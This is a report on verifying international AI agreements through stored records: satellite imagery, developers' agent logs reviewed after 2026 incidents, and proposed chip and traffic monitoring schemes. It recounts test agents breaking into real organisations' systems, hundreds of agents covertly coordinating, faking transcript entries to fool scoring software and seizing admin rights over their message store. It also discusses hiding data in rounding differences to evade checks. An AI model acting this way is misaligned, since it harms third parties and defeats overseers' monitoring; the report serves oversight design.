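Epoch AI's database had 86 sites by September 2026, according to its *AI data centers*. In November Epoch estimated that the database covered 45% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret. Many are small, outside the United States or not yet investigated, but a verifier looking for a hidden site would have to search among them.

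### When companies withhold images

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Planet delayed the release of new images of the Gulf region by four days, then lengthened the delay to two weeks and expanded it to cover all of Iran. Vantor, another large American provider, also restricted access. Its rules allow it to limit who can buy historical images as well as who can order new ones, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Both companies said these measures were their own decisions.

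On 4 April Planet announced that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region taken since 9 March, this time at the US government's request. It would release some of them case by case, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet had restored access by early July. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) cites a November *New York Times* report of new pressure from the Trump administration to withhold sharp images of conflict zones. On 2 December companies were again limiting images of the Middle East, amid fears in Washington that Iran was using them to target American forces, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

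A two-week delay hardly matters to someone who wants to study an image five years later, but an indefinite hold could matter a great deal, even though the image still exists and the company may release it after the war. The risk is greater if the government under suspicion can restrict the images. US law allows the government to restrict high-resolution imaging by American companies on national security or foreign policy grounds (ETV Bharat, *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics*, 2026). China would therefore be unwise to rely on American companies' archives to check American compliance with an AI agreement, and the United States would have similar reasons to distrust Chinese archives.

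Each side could keep images from its own satellites, but smaller countries would need another source. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could promise not to interfere with remote sensing and could exchange data, as the United States and Russia did under their START nuclear treaties. To allow later reanalysis, that promise would also have to cover archived images, and the companies or governments holding them would have to agree not to delete them.

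## AI developers' stored logs re-read after the 2026 incidents

Logs from inside a data centre can record activity that satellites can't see. In the summer of 2026, AI developers searched stored logs of their own models and found intrusions into other organisations' computers that had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. The intrusions weren't treaty violations, and the developers say they never intended them, but finding them this way gives some idea of how well re-reading stored logs can detect past activity.

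The models were working as agents, meaning that they carried out tasks by running commands and using websites over many steps. Each attempt at a task is a run. The transcript of a run contains the instructions, the reasoning the model wrote out, its commands and the results. (A training transcript, by contrast, records how a developer made the model.)

### One disclosure and the searches it prompted

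On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. Two days later its competitor Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model attempting a simulated break-in had entered a real organisation's systems.

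Anthropic had run these tests with Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for several developers. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it reviewed "all relevant logs" after working with one customer on the problem, and that its investigation traced one of the incidents to several customers' models. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026). Google's Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, and Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

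OpenAI was meanwhile reviewing its own earlier training and testing. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company found in mid-August that its models had reached four Australian government websites. On 18 June, a model had gained access to non-public files on one of them, a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

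| Case | Event | Discovery by the developer or tester | Delay | Reason for the search | Holder of the records | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude intrusions | earliest in April | 24 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic and Irregular | victims could examine their own systems; Anthropic promised one redacted transcript |
| Gemini intrusions | May | late July | about 8–13 weeks | another Irregular customer's discovery | Irregular, at least | very little; Google told the three companies but did not name them |
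| Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | up to 55 days | the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI; the Australian agency had its own logs | the agency could compare its logs with OpenAI's account |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | by 21 July | up to 10 days | attack already known when outside reviewers arrived | OpenAI; Hugging Face had its own logs | reviewers read about 1,300 transcripts on terms set with OpenAI |

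The evidence is weakest for the Gemini row. Irregular's account doesn't name Google, so the timing is the main reason to think its log review uncovered the Gemini intrusions.

### Why nobody found them sooner

Olympic laboratories found old steroid use mainly because chemists had developed better tests. Anthropic doesn't describe any comparable advance. It found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, so almost all of the delay came before anyone was looking for them. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

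Live security monitoring detected unusual data transfers during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The test began on 25 July, the monitoring picked up the transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within roughly an hour. The three-day delay may not be typical, because this happened a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when testers had good reason to watch closely.

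The intrusions were also hard to spot. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make, and most existing monitoring tools flag those as well. If one run in 10,000 contained a real intrusion, and a filter caught all of these but also flagged 1% of the other runs, a reviewer would have to examine about 100 harmless runs for each real intrusion.

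Stored logs are easier to search when the question is narrower. Almost every run in a hacking test contains an attack, but very few should contain a connection to the outside internet. Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure to look for such connections, much as a seismologist might know from an informant's tip which hour of a recording to search.

Anthropic would probably have missed the incidents if it had checked only a small sample. They involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and Anthropic would have needed to read 11% of the runs for a 50% chance.

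OpenAI searched on a much larger scale. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November and quotes a description of the review as spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". At one minute per run, a person would need about 1,900 years to read one billion runs, so software must have done most of the reading.

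Neither company's account estimates what share of intrusions its search would miss. A developer could estimate this by inserting transcripts of staged intrusions into its archive and counting how many the search finds, much as the NORSAR seismologists added weakened explosion signals to real recordings. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare intrusion and alerted staff. It could test that claim by running the current monitoring on the June transcripts alongside a large number of harmless ones.

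### From discovery to disclosure

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached hadn't detected the intrusions themselves, and might never have learned of them without the stored transcripts.

OpenAI took much longer over the Medicare case. Its security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September. Those 29 days and the 55 before discovery make up the 84-day delay reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI used an address meant for security tips from the public, and agency staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that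 evening.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware notes that the framework puts cases affecting a third party on a "Slow Track". Some delay in publishing is sensible, because announcing a weakness before the owner has repaired it invites others to use it, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI took four weeks to tell the owner.

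Services Australia was better placed than most outsiders because it had its own logs. Its systems did not detect the intrusion in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Once OpenAI had told the agency what to look for, its staff could search the old logs for anything the model had done beyond what the email described.

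They had good reason to check, because OpenAI's account changed. The email and an 18 September briefing for the responsible minister both said the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. But the later statement reproduced by IT-Online lists credentials among what the model retrieved. OpenAI may have read the transcripts more closely in the meantime, or learned something from the Australian investigation.

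The description of the other three websites also changed. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the activity there appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said in its statement that it was unclear how much of the information on one of the sites, run by the Victorian health department, should have been accessible. First conclusions drawn from an archive may need correcting, and outsiders can do little to correct them without the transcripts or their own records.

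### Outside reviewers read the Hugging Face records

The attack on Hugging Face was already known, so searching those records served mainly to explain it. A researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages.

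About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. By matching messages to transcripts, the reviewers could often trace which agent had proposed an action, which had carried it out and what reasoning each had written at the time. Hugging Face's investigators separately reconstructed about 17,600 actions from their own logs.

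Even so, the reviewers' conclusions depended on which records they received. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to read 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR says the extra data led it to expand and revise its report significantly. For example, the reviewers had thought a recurring label referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

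To estimate how much was still missing, they drew 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the attack. With a sample of 100, that figure could easily be off by six percentage points. A verifier could use the same check on other archives that hold two kinds of record of the same events.

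Some gaps in the transcripts were there from the start. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the reviewers had to reconstruct the times. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so that they could test their method. Technical resets had also erased parts of many transcripts.

The agents had also altered some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to mislead the software scoring their work. All the alterations the reviewers found were small and obvious, but the reviewers couldn't rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy for the reviewers, agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that stored their messages. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially changed the messages, mainly because it saw no successful attempt and little reason for agents to try.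 At the Moscow laboratory, an older copy held by outsiders had settled a similar doubt.

The reviewers could not read so much text, so they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model missed a large amount of data in one draft chart and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but doubts that it would have detected any. A verifier who uses AI to search an archive would be wise to choose a model that the inspected party didn't make, and to have a second model repeat the work.

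Close reading also costs far more than a search for one kind of event. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that rate, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would cost over $40 million. METR's transcripts were unusually long, so that figure is probably too high, but a verifier would still want to search every run cheaply and reserve close reading for those that look suspicious.

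### The developer's control over the search

METR's review was partly independent. OpenAI didn't pay for it, and the reviewers saw the transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. But OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used similar message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The reviewers couldn't retrieve data directly and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had removed anything from the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

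The reviewers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

Outsiders can check even less in the Gemini case. Google plays down the incident by saying that the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. Google saw no need to announce the intrusions because it believed its safety measures had worked. It confirmed them on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular's warning and only after a *Wall Street Journal* report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*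 notes that the affected companies have not been publicly identified, so journalists can't easily ask them what their own logs show.

Other cases may still be unknown to the public. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular's account did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular had also declined to say whether there were any beyond those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced. One such incident involved Google. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident of its own, according to ETV Bharat, which doesn't say how the company found it. If it was among the 141,006 runs searched in July, the search missed it.

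The developers who searched their archives in 2026 did so voluntarily, and the incidents they found embarrassed them but violated no arms control agreement. A developer that expected a severe penalty for each violation in its logs would have much less reason to search them, and some reason to stop keeping logs. The delays before detection were also short. Even the earliest Claude intrusion was less than four months old when Anthropic found it, so these cases don't show whether a company would keep billions of transcripts for ten years, or whether anyone could still interpret them by then.

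## Records an AI agreement could keep for later analysis

The developers who searched their logs in 2026 had kept them for their own reasons. Parties to an agreement limiting AI development would have to decide beforehand which records to keep, who holds them and who may open them. Researchers have proposed several systems since 2023, most of which would check a developer's declared work within weeks or months. Under the most recent design, verifiers would also go back to old records with better software.

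### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme that later ones draw on. The firmware of each AI chip (its built-in software) interrupts the work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights that is in the chip's memory. The moments must be random because a prover who knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The prover stores the copy. The chip also computes a hash of the copy and either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.

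A few weights reveal little about how the developer produced them, so the prover also keeps a training transcript for every run and gives the verifier its hash. When an inspector finds a snapshot's hash on a chip, the prover has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The verifier then picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the training between them, on a small cluster that both sides trust. The transcript passes if

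‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

Here Wᵢ₊ₖ is the checkpoint the prover recorded k training steps after checkpoint Wᵢ, W′ᵢ₊ₖ is the one the verifier gets by repeating those steps, and ε is the tolerance for small differences between machines. Repeating a few segments takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

Inspectors don't need to visit every chip either. In Shavit's model, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating hash is

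q = (n/C) × (1 − e^(−ft)),

where n is the number of chips in the forbidden run, C is the number the prover owns, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day and t is the length of the run in days. Suppose a developer reaches the legal limit, carries on for another 10²⁵ operations and finishes within 30 days. At peak speed that would take about 3,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If the developer owns 100,000 of them and each takes a snapshot every ten days on average, q is about 3.6%, and inspecting 63 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one incriminating hash.

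Keeping the hashes longer would reduce the number of inspectors needed. Inspecting 20 chips in the month after the run gives a 52% chance of catching it. If the hashes stay on the chips for a year, inspecting 20 different chips each month raises the chance above 99.9%, as long as the developer still has the chips.

Shavit expected inspectors to look back over the past few months, not years. He argued that the prover has to commit to a transcript before knowing how the verifier will test it, and that the verifier can keep its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods. This argument applies even more strongly to a long archive, because a spy might steal a secret test that already exists but couldn't steal one that hasn't been invented yet.

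Nobody has built the whole system. The method of repeating segments comes from research on proving who trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to forge transcripts that pass the check. Shavit's version is harder to secure because the prover has the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. Baker and colleagues cite a later protocol for checking transcripts that Choi and others tested in 2023, but that test doesn't show that the method would detect forgeries by a government's best forgers.

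### Registries, chip logs and sensors

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry by rerunning part of the work, and the two sides add up the hours. The time left unexplained must be too short for a forbidden run.

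This method gives a reason to keep registries even if technology doesn't improve. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips as fast as an H100 and can't account for 3% of their time. In a month, that time allows at most about 8 × 10²³ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The unaccounted time in one month is therefore too short for a banned run, but a year of it would allow a run more than nine times the limit. A verifier who discards each month's registry after approving it would miss a run that the developer had spread over the year.

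Baker and colleagues divide the options into six layers. Three collect machine records from chip logs, network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Testimony can't be reanalysed with a better algorithm, but it may be the best source of tips about which machine records to re-examine.

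However, they are wary of keeping the data. They suggest storing it for perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong. They also suggest customers could keep their own logs, small customers could be exempt, and the prover might store only a random sample. These measures are sensible ways to protect privacy, but they would leave a later analyst with much less to examine.

### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

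The most recent design records the traffic on a data centre's cables, so it doesn't need special chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that all data entering or leaving the data centre would have to pass through.

The gateway first removes places where the prover could hide a message. The sender can freely fill some fields in each data packet's header, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. The prover and verifier generate these numbers together. Each commits to a number, both reveal them, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the prover could otherwise encode a message in the gaps between them.

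It then hashes the packets' contents in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover an identical copy of this signal, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. Rival states would probably never trust each other's chips, but both can inspect a splitter, which in its simplest form is two strands of glass fused together.

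The prover keeps the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how the verifier would use it. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover brings the matching data into a sealed room within its own data centre. The room contains at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and look for forbidden uses. They release a result only if all the sets agree.

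Cankaya explicitly argues for reanalysis. A violator may be able to fool any one screening method, but if verifiers can recheck old records with newer software, the violator must also guess what that software will miss. The taps are therefore simple and record everything, and verifiers can keep replacing the programs that interpret the data.

Nobody has built the gateway, though many of its parts exist. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled 39 megabits a second, about one eight-thousandth of the traffic they estimate for a data centre with 100,000 chips. Dedicated hardware would be far faster, so speed is probably a smaller problem than showing that the parts work together when a government is trying to defeat them.

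Harack (2026) reports in *AI Verification* that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a related technique, which lets several organisations inspect a program and then run it on their private data without revealing the data to one another. Such demonstrations depend on hardware that supports secret computation, and Harack warns against assuming that current commercial versions would withstand attacks by the United States or China. For the most sensitive work, he proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where the prover would later open its commitments.

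| Proposal | Records | Holder | Intended use of old records | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | weight snapshots, training transcripts and their hashes | prover; the hashes stay on the chips or go to a trusted server | inspections covering the past few months | researchers have tested transcript checks; no full system |
| Scher and Thiergart | registry of chip activity | data centre | rerunning part of the declared work | inspectors could count chips now; most technical methods need years of research |
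| Baker and colleagues | chip logs, copied traffic and sensor readings | mainly the prover or its customers | checks soon afterwards, then deletion | some chip security features are on sale; taps and sensors need more work |
| Cankaya and colleagues | all traffic in and out, and its hashes | prover keeps the traffic; both sides keep the hashes | random challenges for as long as the agreement lasts | parts are on sale; no demonstration device |

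### Storage and sampling

One checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints would take up 2 petabytes. Their hashes, at 32 bytes each, would total 32 kilobytes, about the size of a short text document. To repeat the training exactly, the prover also has to save the state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A common type keeps two further numbers for each weight, which at four bytes each would bring the total to 10 petabytes. At the price Cankaya and colleagues give for hard drives, €500 for 28 terabytes, that would cost about €180,000, a small fraction of the cost of training such a model.

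Traffic takes up more space. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre whose 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If it sends each token separately in a 200-byte wrapper, it produces 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing that would take about €22.5 million of drives, which they put at less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Ten years of data would need about €225 million of drives, before any spare copies or replacements. Nearly all of those 200 bytes are the same for every token, so if the prover stored only the tokens, at three bytes each, and rebuilt the wrappers when needed, a year's traffic would take up about 19 petabytes.

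Checking all these records would take much more computing than storing them, so the verifier checks a random sample. If 1% of the records are false and the check always recognises a false one, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This holds whether the archive contains a million records or a trillion. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs about 3,000 records for the same chance. In the 1% case, checking 300 different records years later raises the overall chance from 95% to 99.8%.

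Real checks will miss some false records. Suppose the first method recognises only half of them, which gives the first round a 78% chance of success, and a later method recognises them all. Rechecking the same 300 records with the later method raises the overall chance to 95%, while checking 300 new ones raises it to almost 99%. New records are therefore the better choice, but they are available only if the prover has kept the whole archive, not just the first sample, as Baker and colleagues suggest for privacy. The verifier should also draw the sample only after the prover has committed to the records. Otherwise, as Baker and colleagues point out, the prover might adjust its behaviour according to which records the verifier picks.

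Sampling works best for violations that involve many false records, as a large hidden training run probably would, and is nearly useless for a single dangerous act. If ten records in a billion are false, a sample of 300 has about a three-in-a-million chance of including one. To find so few, the verifier needs a tip or a method efficient enough to run on the whole archive.

### Lost, refused and unreadable records

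Because nobody can reanalyse a hash alone, an agreement has to say what happens when the prover fails to produce a record.

Under Cankaya's rule, the prover fails the challenge outright if a record is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the record matches but rerunning the computation gives a different result, or if the computers in the sealed room disagree, the two sides investigate, because the cause may be technical.

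The strict rule could work well for recent records but would be harsh on old ones. Suppose an honest prover keeps one copy of each record and accidentally loses 0.1% of its records each year. After ten years it has lost about 1%, so a challenge of 300 random records has a 95% chance of hitting at least one gap. If the prover keeps two copies that fail independently, it loses both copies of only about 0.01% of its records, and the chance falls to 3%. An agreement with a strict rule should therefore require a second copy, and preferably regular checks to find and replace damaged files.

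An agreement could also let the prover report losses before the verifier asks, up to an agreed limit. A disk failure destroys records regardless of their contents, so if a prover reports its losses before each draw and they look random, it has probably been unlucky. A prover that discovers a gap only when challenged looks more suspicious. A milder penalty, based on compute accounting, would be to count chip time with missing records as unexplained. A few gaps would then do little harm to an honest prover, but nobody could hide a large run by deleting its records.

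Refusal is easier to interpret. Shavit compares it to refusing a financial audit and would treat it as an indication of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors make a similar presumption, and suggest that an agreement could define refusal itself as a violation. The presumption seems weaker for old records, because a new government might refuse to open a predecessor's files to protect military secrets unrelated to the agreement. The parties could prepare for this with a series of steps like those Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings: requests for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the prover's computers. Most of these would still be possible ten years later, though a shutdown makes sense only if the verifier suspects that the violation is continuing.

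A prover may also produce a record that nobody can use. If the data centre encrypts its internal traffic, the archive is unreadable without the keys. To rerun a computation exactly, the verifier also needs to know the order in which the original chips added numbers. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, but adding the two fours first and then 1,000 gives 1,010. Cankaya therefore wants the prover to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips, and how many requests they processed together. With this information, an analyst could imitate the original hardware in software even if no working chips of that type remained. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with four billion weights, which is small by current standards.

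### What later methods could add

The safest prediction is that recomputation will get cheaper. In the earlier example, rerunning 1% of a run's segments gave about a 10% chance of catching a violation confined to ten segments. If the cost halves every two years, the same budget would cover 32% of the segments after ten years and raise that chance to 98%. The gain could be smaller if the verifier has to emulate obsolete chips in software, which is slower than running the original hardware.

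More exact recomputation could reveal violations that the first analysis mistook for rounding errors, much as more sensitive steroid tests revealed doping that earlier tests had missed in old urine samples. When a verifier reruns a model's answers, it has to accept small differences, and a prover could use them to hide messages. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the best published method leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could send out 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. If the prover also stored the details needed for exact recomputation, a later verifier could check whether each difference was a real rounding error instead of accepting it.

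Old power readings might also become more informative. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a verifier could reliably distinguish training from other work by power use alone if a state were trying to disguise the training. They think temporary access to the code would help by providing correctly labelled examples. A verifier that obtained such access in 2032 could compare the examples with readings from 2028, much as seismologists compare a known explosion with old recordings. The comparison would be weaker if the developer had changed its chips in the meantime or the meter had taken readings too rarely.

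AI models could read much of the stored data. Cankaya cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which a language model examined records of power, temperature and memory use, judged whether a computer was training a model or running one, and gave its reasons. Future models will probably be better at this, but a prover might plant text in its records to mislead the AI inspector, as agents in the Hugging Face attack planted false entries in their own transcripts.

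New knowledge may help as much as new software. A former engineer might reveal that the company disguised training as customer requests, or leaked code might show how it did so. The verifier could then search ten years of records for signs of that method. This search would probably require the full traffic or a detailed registry, not just a summary.

### Work that nobody recorded

None of these methods can reveal computing done outside the monitored data centres. Shavit notes that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features his scheme needs. His scheme would also have to exempt some chips used for other purposes, such as climate modelling, until there is a reliable way to distinguish that work from AI work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside monitored facilities,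 but enforcing that limit depends on finding the chips.

The gateway leaves a similar gap inside a monitored building, because it records what crosses the boundary but not what the chips do in between. A prover could train a forbidden model and keep it in the building, or try to send out the results by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design relies on physical security to block these routes, and that verifiers would need other evidence that the chips had no spare time for hidden work.

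An archive can still provide indirect evidence of a hidden site. If a developer trains a model in secret and later runs it in a monitored data centre, the model's weights will appear in the records there without a matching training transcript. The verifier would know that somebody had trained the model elsewhere, but not where or with how much computing power. To avoid this risk, the developer would have to run the model on hidden chips as well as train it on them.

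### Secrecy

The main drawback of keeping these records is the risk to secrets, because a future spy could extract anything from the archive that a future verifier could. The archive would contain model weights, training data and code, along with whatever customers had typed, which might include medical histories or classified documents.

The risk grows with the retention period. If a thief has a 1% chance each year of breaking in and taking everything stored at the time, an archive that keeps ten years of data exposes, on average, ten times as much per year as an archive that keeps one. The deterrent effect grows more slowly, since in the simple model most of it comes in the first decade. Some secrets also lose their value faster than others. Competitors may have little use for a five-year-old model, while a patient's records stay sensitive for life.

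Nuclear inspectors also had to take measurements that could expose secrets, and they gave up reanalysis to protect those secrets. A detector placed next to a warhead records a radiation spectrum, which can reveal details of the design. Engineers therefore developed information barriers, sealed devices that analyse the spectrum and show the inspector only whether the object passed. Cankaya describes two of them: CIVET, which runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and TRIS, which uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed spectrum. These devices are meant to erase the raw measurement after giving the result, so if someone later finds a flaw in the analysis, nobody can correct it. Weapons states accepted this because a warhead design stays secret for decades and inspectors can often measure the warhead again. A verifier can't measure a training run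 again after it ends, so it can't redo the analysis if it has discarded the records.

The simplest alternative is to let the prover keep the data. No new organisation then holds the secrets, and developers usually keep their training data anyway, for debugging and further runs. Some companies, however, promise certain customers not to keep their data at all. The prover can also destroy or edit the archive, as happened at the Moscow laboratory. The verifier's hashes would expose any editing, but only a penalty or a second copy protects against deletion.

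Joint custody would provide that copy. The prover could encrypt its records, deposit them at a neutral site and split the key so that neither side could open them alone. But the prover would have to trust the encryption to hold for as long as the secrets matter, and a thief could copy the files today and wait for better ways to break it. Future technology, usually an advantage of keeping an archive, would then work against an honest prover. Cankaya's design rules out joint custody because confidential data must not leave the prover's facility, even encrypted. An acceptable compromise might be two copies at separate sites under the prover's control, with inspectors guarding the doors of both.

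Sealed recomputation limits what the verifier can learn, but a verifier that may run any program returning yes or no could still extract a secret by asking whether each bit is a one. A 256-bit encryption key would take 256 questions. A one-terabyte model would take eight trillion, so the danger is mainly to short secrets such as passwords and keys. The prover would therefore want to inspect each program first. But as Harack points out, a developer that knows a test can prepare its model to pass it. This is less of a problem for old records, because their contents are already fixed. The verifier can reveal a new test without affecting the result, though the test may then be less useful on future records.

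Cryptography may eventually remove the need for the sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a statement about its data is true without revealing anything else about the data. One published system needs about 13 minutes on one chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day, enough to establish with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of requests involved cheating. The largest models would need much more computing, and such proofs don't yet reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips. But if the method matures, the prover could apply it to records it had committed to years earlier, keeping the rest of their contents secret.

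Finally, the agreement could set deletion dates, after which a missing record would no longer count against the prover, and the prover would have its own reasons to erase it. The agreement could let the prover delete customer conversations after a few months but require it to keep training transcripts, chip registries and hashes for ten years. This would make it harder to search later for forbidden uses of a model, but it would preserve most of the evidence about how developers trained the model, at much less risk to the public. The verifier would need a way to delay the deletion of records already in dispute, with some limit so that it couldn't suspend every deadline.

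### Retention duties in current law

Existing laws require much less. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Systems are classed as high-risk mainly for their uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, not for the size of their training runs. Legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. The act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, but this documentation doesn't include the data and checkpoints needed to repeat part of a training run.

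New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to replicate them, for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The governor signed the act after agreeing amendments that replaced much of the text, so the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 may not include this duty. Even as passed, the duty covered tests of finished models and did not extend to records that would reveal an undeclared training run.

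Full copies of network traffic are rarer still. Cankaya notes that a US government memorandum required federal civilian agencies with the highest level of logging to keep such copies for only 72 hours, and that the government replaced the memorandum with a risk-based policy in May 2026. A duty to keep copies longer might conflict with privacy law, which generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. None of these rules gives a foreign verifier access to a developer's records, so the parties to an AI agreement would have to create both a duty to keep the records and a right to access them.

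## How late a finding can come and still matter for AI

Suppose a verifier proves from stored records that a company or state secretly trained a forbidden model three years earlier, in violation of an agreement. Nobody can reliably take back the model the way sports officials can reassign a medal. A trillion weights fit on a single hard drive, so a violator who surrenders one copy may have hidden another.

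### The case against late detection

Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement has to stop anyone from training dangerous AI systems in the first place. Once such a system exists, inspectors would have to control running models as well as training them, which would take more invasive measures.

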